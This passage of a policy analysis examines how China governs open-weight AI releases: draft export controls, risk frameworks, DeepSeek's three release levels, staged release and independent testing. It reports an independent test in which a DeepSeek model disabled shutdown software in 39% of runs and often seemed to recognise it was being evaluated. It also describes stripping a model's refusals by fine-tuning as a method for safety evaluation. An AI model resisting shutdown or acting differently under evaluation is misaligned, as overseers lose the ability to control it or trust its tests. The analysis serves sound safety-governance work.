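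Safety and strategic advantage overlap most in hacking. Charles Li of TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly regards the hacking abilities of Chinese models as strategic assets that justify tighter export controls. A ban on exporting malicious-code technology would keep it from foreign criminals and governments but leave it available to the Chinese state. ChinaTalk also quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi tied the protection of intellectual property to national security, so the officials who wrote the draft may not have felt they had to choose between safety and strategic advantage.

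A more modest explanation, from ChinaTalk, is that Beijing is using registration to learn what companies export so that it can better decide what to license. Colville likewise concludes that the priority seems to be monitoring exports rather than obstructing them. This explains the registration duty and the ministries' vagueness about what counts as exporting a model, but not the proposed bans, which would do little to help the ministries gather information.

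The draft's entries probably have different purposes, with the malicious-code ban aimed at preventing misuse and most of the frontier entry aimed at protecting an asset. The ministries would mainly monitor open-weight releases at first, but that could change without a new law. Colville points out that even if the ministries approve everything to begin with, they would have the means to delay, block or channel releases of China's best open-source AI.

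### Control before the download

Unlike much of the frameworks' advice, refusing an export licence doesn't rely on safeguards. If a developer can't publish a model's weights, people have no copies to alter, so the control works equally well against careless hobbyists and skilled criminals. Developers also can't lawfully export a restricted model without a licence, whereas they can ignore TC260's advice to test a model before launch.

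An automatic licence removes most of this advantage. To prevent misuse, the ministry would have to make the licence conditional on something relevant, such as tests of the model with its refusals removed. The registration form instead covers the technology code, user, end use, secrecy grade and recipient, who for a public release could be anyone.

The draft may already be influencing developers. Ding and Anderson link it to recent Chinese models with weaker hacking abilities, although the companies that released them had other reasons to be careful.

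The controls cannot restrict weights that are already public, including those of GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and K3. The exception for public technology reflects this, but ChinaTalk observes that it also gives companies an incentive to release models above the thresholds before the rule becomes final. Developers who rush a release have less time to test for dangerous abilities.

An export rule does not cover misuse inside China, because the user moves no technology across a border. This is true whether a gang in Shenzhen uses a downloaded Chinese model to defraud people in the city or a hacker in China runs DeepSeek on a local computer to attack a ministry in Europe.

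The exemption for "lightweight" models that run on a user's own device leaves another gap. Jincheng Tongda & Neal note that the ministry hasn't fully defined these models and warn companies not to rely on the label alone. The exemption makes commercial sense for phones and laptops, but it covers the models that the largest number of people can run in private.

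## Voluntary safety policies of Chinese laboratories and companies

A few Chinese laboratories and companies have written their own rules for deciding whether a model is safe enough to publish. These voluntary policies deal directly with the release of a model's weights, which TC260's guidance doesn't treat as a separate stage. In the second half of 2026, some companies also withheld weights, reduced their models' hacking abilities or had outsiders examine a model before releasing it.

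### Red and yellow lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute, and Concordia AI published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in 2025, and it has since reached version 2.0. The laboratory also tests models against the framework. Its safety project, AI45Lab, has published a technical report, F1.0, and an update, F1.5, which evaluates newer models.

The framework has two kinds of threshold. A red line is an outcome nobody should accept, and a yellow line is an early warning that a model may be getting close to a red line. The lines cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, large-scale manipulation and loss of control over AI.

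Developers judge a model's risk by what it can do, who might cause harm with it and where people will use it. For example, a model that can explain why a virus culture failed is less dangerous in a supervised hospital laboratory than on a website open to everyone. This assessment puts the model in one of three zones. Developers can release a green-zone model with ordinary monitoring, but a yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. A red-zone model calls for limits on its deployment or even its development.

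For models in the yellow zone, version 2.0 relies on checking customers' identities, restricting the model's inputs and outputs, and overseeing where people deploy it, according to Tse and colleagues. None of these measures work once someone has downloaded the weights, so the same model could be acceptable as a hosted service but unacceptable as open weights.

### Stricter thresholds for open weights

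Concordia AI and Z.ai published their framework for open-weight models in November 2026 as a companion to version 2.0. The framework applies only to models whose dangerous abilities approach or match those of the best available models. Its main proposal is to set danger thresholds at a lower level of ability for open-weight models than for closed ones.

Tse and colleagues base this partly on who can use the weights. They distinguish ordinary users who copy published jailbreaks, skilled developers with one powerful machine, professional teams, and groups with resources comparable to the model developer's. All four groups can download publicly released weights.

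Suppose a model can guide a trained chemist through the hardest step in making a toxic gas. A company might keep the risk tolerable by offering the model only to known laboratories and watching for suspicious requests. If it publishes the same model's weights, it has little room for error, because it has to assume that some users will be unsupervised and will remove the refusals.

The companion also covers how well society can withstand the harm. Better cyber defences, or companies that check orders for synthetic DNA, could make a given model safe enough to release. This is sensible, but hard to apply to a model that people can download anywhere in the world. A bank in Singapore may be ready for a model that finds software flaws while a rural hospital elsewhere isn't, and both face attackers with the same model. Tse and colleagues refer to the resilience of "the receiving society" but don't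 explain which society a developer should consider.

They also recommend judging the factors together instead of testing each one separately. This lets developers consider unusual combinations of risks, but a company that wants to publish a model also has considerable freedom to decide that society is resilient enough.

### Testing what others could make of the model

The companion's advice on testing is more concrete. Tse and colleagues want developers to attack their own model before release and measure the most dangerous abilities they can get out of it. As well as fine-tuning the model, testers should try editing its weights directly, merging it with another model and quantising it, which means storing its parameters less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Ordinary users quantise models to save memory, so a safeguard that fails under quantisation could fail without malicious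 intent.

Outside auditors need full access to the weights for this work. If they can only type questions into a chatbot, they may learn that it refuses but not what it would say if it didn't refuse.

The safety gap is the difference in dangerous ability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that this gap grows as models get larger. A developer planning to train a much larger model should therefore estimate in advance what the model could do without its safeguards. It should also test the model again after changing the training data, adding new tools or changing how the model is released. For example, a company that has tested a chatbot and later decides to publish the weights can't simply reuse the old results.

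The companion warns that existing tests can overstate how durable safeguards are, for example because testers miss an attack that a real attacker would try. It therefore recommends treating risk estimates for open-weight models as more uncertain than those for hosted ones.

### Release in stages

The companion defines the three zones in its own way. A developer can fully release the weights of a green-zone model only if the risk is broadly acceptable for altered copies as well as the original. For a yellow-zone model, Tse and colleagues recommend a restricted or staged release. The developer might give the model to vetted researchers first, allow only approved users to download it, or offer it as a service while deciding whether to release the weights. A red-zone model stays unpublished until the developer has evaluated it again.

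Staged release delays public access to a model's weights, but this reduces risk only if the developer uses the time to improve the model or defenders use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems. Restricting downloads to approved users can also fail, because any one of them can share the weights.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a report that compares ways of classifying AI risks, suggests a stricter approach. It calls for evaluation before deployment and "retained means of intervention" when consequences are severe and hard to reverse. Taken literally, the second condition would rule out publishing the weights of any model that could cause such harm. For other situations, the report calls only for routine management and periodic review, which would still allow the release of most open models.

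### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek's policy matters more in practice because it sets out what one of the most important Chinese developers will do with its own models. The company had previously published little about its safety testing. In September 2025, South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that DeepSeek had run such tests internally. When the company released V3.2 that December, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention of pre-release safety tests in the documentation. Transformer thought the model probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous, but called it extremely irresponsible to skip the tests, if DeepSeek did so.

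A year later, DeepSeek published a summary of its policy on "systemic risks", by which it means large-scale dangers from powerful abilities that have both good and bad uses. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation and escape from human control. ITHome's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*, a Chinese news report of 3 December 2026, describes three levels:

| Level | How capable the model is | Conditions for publishing the weights |
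|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest existing open-weight model | None beyond being at this level |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | Red-line analysis, strict risk reduction, explicit approval and a test "without guardrails"; DeepSeek must also consider a staged release |
| L3 | At or above the global frontier | Red-line analysis, proof of a sufficient safety margin and an internal record |

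The L3 rule is the strictest. DeepSeek may not publish an L3 model unless it can show that the remaining risk is well short of its red lines, so it should keep the weights private if it is unsure. This is a better default for open weights than publishing and waiting for problems, since DeepSeek could still release the model later.

However, the meaning of "sufficient" is unclear because ITHome gives no figure for the margin. It also doesn't say who approves an L2 release or mention outside reviewers, so the people who judge the margin may work for the company that wants to release the model.

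### What a test without guardrails would miss

The Chinese term for the L2 test, 无护栏评测, literally means "evaluation without guardrails". In AI, guardrails are often the filters that a company runs around its model, so the term probably means that DeepSeek tests the weights without the filters of its online service. This is a useful way to test a model that people can download.

But a model without filters may still have its trained refusals. ITHome doesn't mention fine-tuning or any other deliberate removal of refusals, so its account gives no grounds for assuming that DeepSeek tests an altered copy. "Guardrails" could cover trained refusals too, but a company that meant to include them should say so. There are three different tests it could run:

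- It tests the online service with all its filters, which shows what an ordinary customer can get.
- It tests the weights without filters but with the refusals intact, which shows what someone can get from an unaltered download.
- It removes the refusals and tests again, which shows more of what a determined attacker could get.

If a model refused all 100 questions that testers asked about making nerve agents, it would look harmless in the second test. If the testers then fine-tuned it until it stopped refusing, it might give accurate instructions, or it might give confident nonsense because it never learned the chemistry. The second test can't distinguish between a model that knows the chemistry and one that doesn't, though the first is far more dangerous to publish.

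The unaltered V4-Pro already helps with hacking, so the difference matters less there than for chemical and biological threats. Manipulation probably falls between the two. A model may refuse to write lies for a named election campaign, but writing them would take the same ordinary persuasive skill it uses in other answers.

Escape from human control requires different tests, because a model may exceed its limits without anyone asking it to. Concordia AI and Z.ai left this risk out of their companion document, arguing that no substantial evidence shows open release makes it worse. DeepSeek's policy includes it, but the company's guardrail test may be a poor measure of it.

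### Measuring danger against rivals

DeepSeek's levels depend on what other companies have released. If the strongest open-weight model scores 70 on a general benchmark and the strongest closed model scores 85, a new DeepSeek model that scores 75 is at L2 and needs the extra tests. If another company then publishes an open-weight model that scores 80, a later DeepSeek model that scores 78 is only at L1 and can be released without those tests, even though it is more capable than the earlier one.

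The argument for this approach is that DeepSeek would add little danger, because an attacker who can already download the 80-point model has no obvious need for the 78-point one. Tse and colleagues also favour comparing a model with what is already available, and would require the most intensive checks for open models that are more capable than the best closed ones. But they warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases, even when each one looks acceptable, and recommend that developers review the threshold periodically. If every company compared its models only with the strongest open model, one careless release could loosen the rules for all of them.

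Attackers also don't always choose the most capable model, and have often preferred DeepSeek's models because they were cheap and had weak guardrails. A cheap L1 model could therefore add real danger. A general benchmark may also miss this danger, since a model that trails its rivals overall can still lead them in one dangerous subject.

Who measures a model's capabilities also matters. CAISI placed DeepSeek V4 Pro much further behind the American frontier than the company's own results implied. A difference like that could determine whether a model close to the boundary is classified as L2 or L3. DeepSeek has an incentive to advertise high scores, which would push its models towards the stricter level, but its incentive to publish the weights would favour a lower classification. An outside test could settle which level applies.

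### What companies did with their releases

Several companies took precautions in 2026, though none is known to have followed a policy as specific as DeepSeek's. Alibaba introduced the latest version of its flagship Qwen series without publishing the weights, according to Ding and Anderson. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot AI did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, Z.ai reviewed the model and warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems.

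These steps offer very different protection once someone tries to fine-tune the model:

| Step | Protection against fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Withholding the weights | Strong, because outsiders have no copy to alter |
| Leaving hacking material out of the training data | Partial, because an attacker can train the model on that material or supply it later |
| Training the model to refuse hacking requests | Weak, because fine-tuning can remove the refusals |
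| Warning organisations about flaws | Unaffected for the flaws they repair |
| Letting selected partners examine the model | None by itself; it depends on what the developer does with their findings |

Alibaba's decision is the most reliable of these for the new model, but it doesn't affect earlier Qwen models, which many people have already downloaded and modified. Criminals who can't get the new weights can use an older version or another company's model, without any extra ability the new one has. Losing that ability may matter a great deal for finding software flaws but hardly at all for writing scam letters.

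What Tencent and Moonshot did is harder to judge because Ding and Anderson don't explain how the companies reduced their models' abilities. If the companies only trained the finished model to decline hacking tasks or perform badly at them, the change would be much easier to undo than if they had removed material about attacks from the training data. An outsider could test this by fine-tuning the published weights on a small set of hacking examples and measuring how quickly the model improves. A sudden recovery would suggest that the company had mostly hidden the ability.

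Xiaojian Li, who founded the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material from training balances cost and effectiveness well, but that no method can eliminate all of a model's risk. The recent models also have better defensive skills, and because attackers can use many of the same skills, this may limit how much danger the companies can remove.

Tencent's precautions may not extend beyond hacking to subjects such as biology. Its chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said in November that models would become capable of real harm through hacking, and soon through biology. A model trained without hacking material could still know a great deal about biological viruses.

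### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 is the best practical example of the staged approach. Tse and colleagues write that the company, citing the model's potential for both good and harmful uses, first let vetted security partners evaluate it in controlled settings. It then widened access and offered the model through an API. It published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations and release preparations.

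This order meant that Z.ai could have delayed the release and warned hospitals if a partner had found that the model could break into their networks.

The warnings that Z.ai sent to organisations may be its most durable precaution, since they don't depend on the model. If Z.ai reports a flaw in a company's login software and the company repairs it, an attacker who removes every refusal from GLM-5.3 still can't use that flaw against customers who have installed the repair. But the model may help attackers find flaws that Z.ai missed.

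Z.ai employees helped write the document that presents this release as an example for others. The document describes the order of events but not what the partners found or whether Z.ai changed the model as a result. If the partners tested only the original model with its refusals in place, they may have missed what an altered copy could do.

### Who checks the companies

Chinese developers publish few test results that outsiders could use to check their claims. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine large Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The developers had published model-specific safety results for only 31 of them, or 3.6%, according to World Journal's *路透：中國AI開發商僅對3.6%已發表模型公布安全測試*, which carried a Reuters report. For nine of these, the results were available by release.

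The 3.6% figure probably makes the situation look somewhat worse than it is, because not all 857 models needed extensive tests. The companies may also have tested models without publishing the results. But SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public test results on hacking, biological risks or loss of control. Tests for these risks matter most when deciding whether to publish weights.

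DeepSeek's L3 rule wouldn't necessarily change this, because the record it requires is internal. A regulator might ask to see it, but a hospital that uses the model or a researcher who doubts the safety margin would have to trust the company.

Independent groups have begun to run their own tests. In October 2026, Fangcun AI put DeepSeek V4.1 Flash through 34 evaluations without funding or special access from DeepSeek, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. The model did better than earlier V4 versions in several tests. But when warned that it was about to be shut down, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of runs. This fell to 2% when the instructions explicitly told it to allow shutdown.

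Fangcun's evaluation is useful independent evidence about control, but it can't replace a test of DeepSeek's safeguards against misuse. Fangcun used the company's public API, so it tested a hosted model rather than a deliberately altered copy. It also cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated, so the model might behave differently in normal use. The same problem could affect DeepSeek's own tests.

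Fangcun's chief scientist, Dong Yinpeng, argues in Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* that safety training isn't enough and that people also need to monitor a model while it runs. That is good advice for a company that deploys an open-weight model, but someone who has deliberately removed the model's refusals is unlikely to add a monitor. In the same article, Li welcomes the access that open weights give outside researchers. They could use it to run the tests on altered copies that developers' policies omit or describe too vaguely.

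### Safety and commercial interest

Safety may not have been Alibaba's main reason for withholding its weights. Ding and Anderson describe this decision alongside safety measures at other companies, but they don't quote Alibaba giving safety as its reason. The company had already withheld the weights of Qwen-3.7 before the Commerce Ministry proposed its export controls. It had a commercial reason to withhold weights again, because it can charge for access to a model that nobody else can run.

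The reductions in hacking ability are harder to explain by profit alone, since hacking skills overlap with the programming skills that customers pay for. They may be partly a response to the proposed ban on exporting technology that generates malicious code, in which case they aren't entirely voluntary. A company may also not want to be known for supplying the model used in the next large attack. These motives affect how long the precautions will last, though they don't make them less effective. A developer that weakens its model only because it expects a ban might restore the ability if the final rule is milder.

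By contrast, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that the company would keep publishing its strongest models and that he saw this as a long-term strategy, not a sacrifice, according to DonanımHaber's *Amerikalıları zora sokabilir*, a Turkish technology report. He argued that giving away the weights doesn't by itself create a strong competitor, because running a model for many customers still takes expensive hardware and engineering skill. He also said that DeepSeek used the same models internally that it released to the public.

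### Further than the official texts

On paper, the voluntary policies go further than TC260's frameworks in dealing with open-weight releases. DeepSeek names circumstances in which it may not publish a model, and Concordia AI and Z.ai explain how to test what a model can still do after someone removes its safeguards. According to Tse and colleagues, TC260 recommends that developers and open-source communities work together to disclose risks, define prohibited uses and clarify security obligations. These aims are worthwhile, but a company could pursue all of them and still publish a dangerous model.

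Regulators can turn the advice in the official texts into standards that apply to every developer, an advantage the voluntary policies lack. DeepSeek's policy applies only to DeepSeek, which can change it at any time. Even if the company follows it strictly, a less careful competitor can publish an equally capable model.

The policy will be harder to follow if DeepSeek catches up with the best closed models. Liang has promised to keep publishing the company's strongest models, but the L3 rule would then allow this only if every one of them had a sufficient safety margin. If one didn't, DeepSeek would have to break either the promise or the rule, and breaking the rule would be irreversible.
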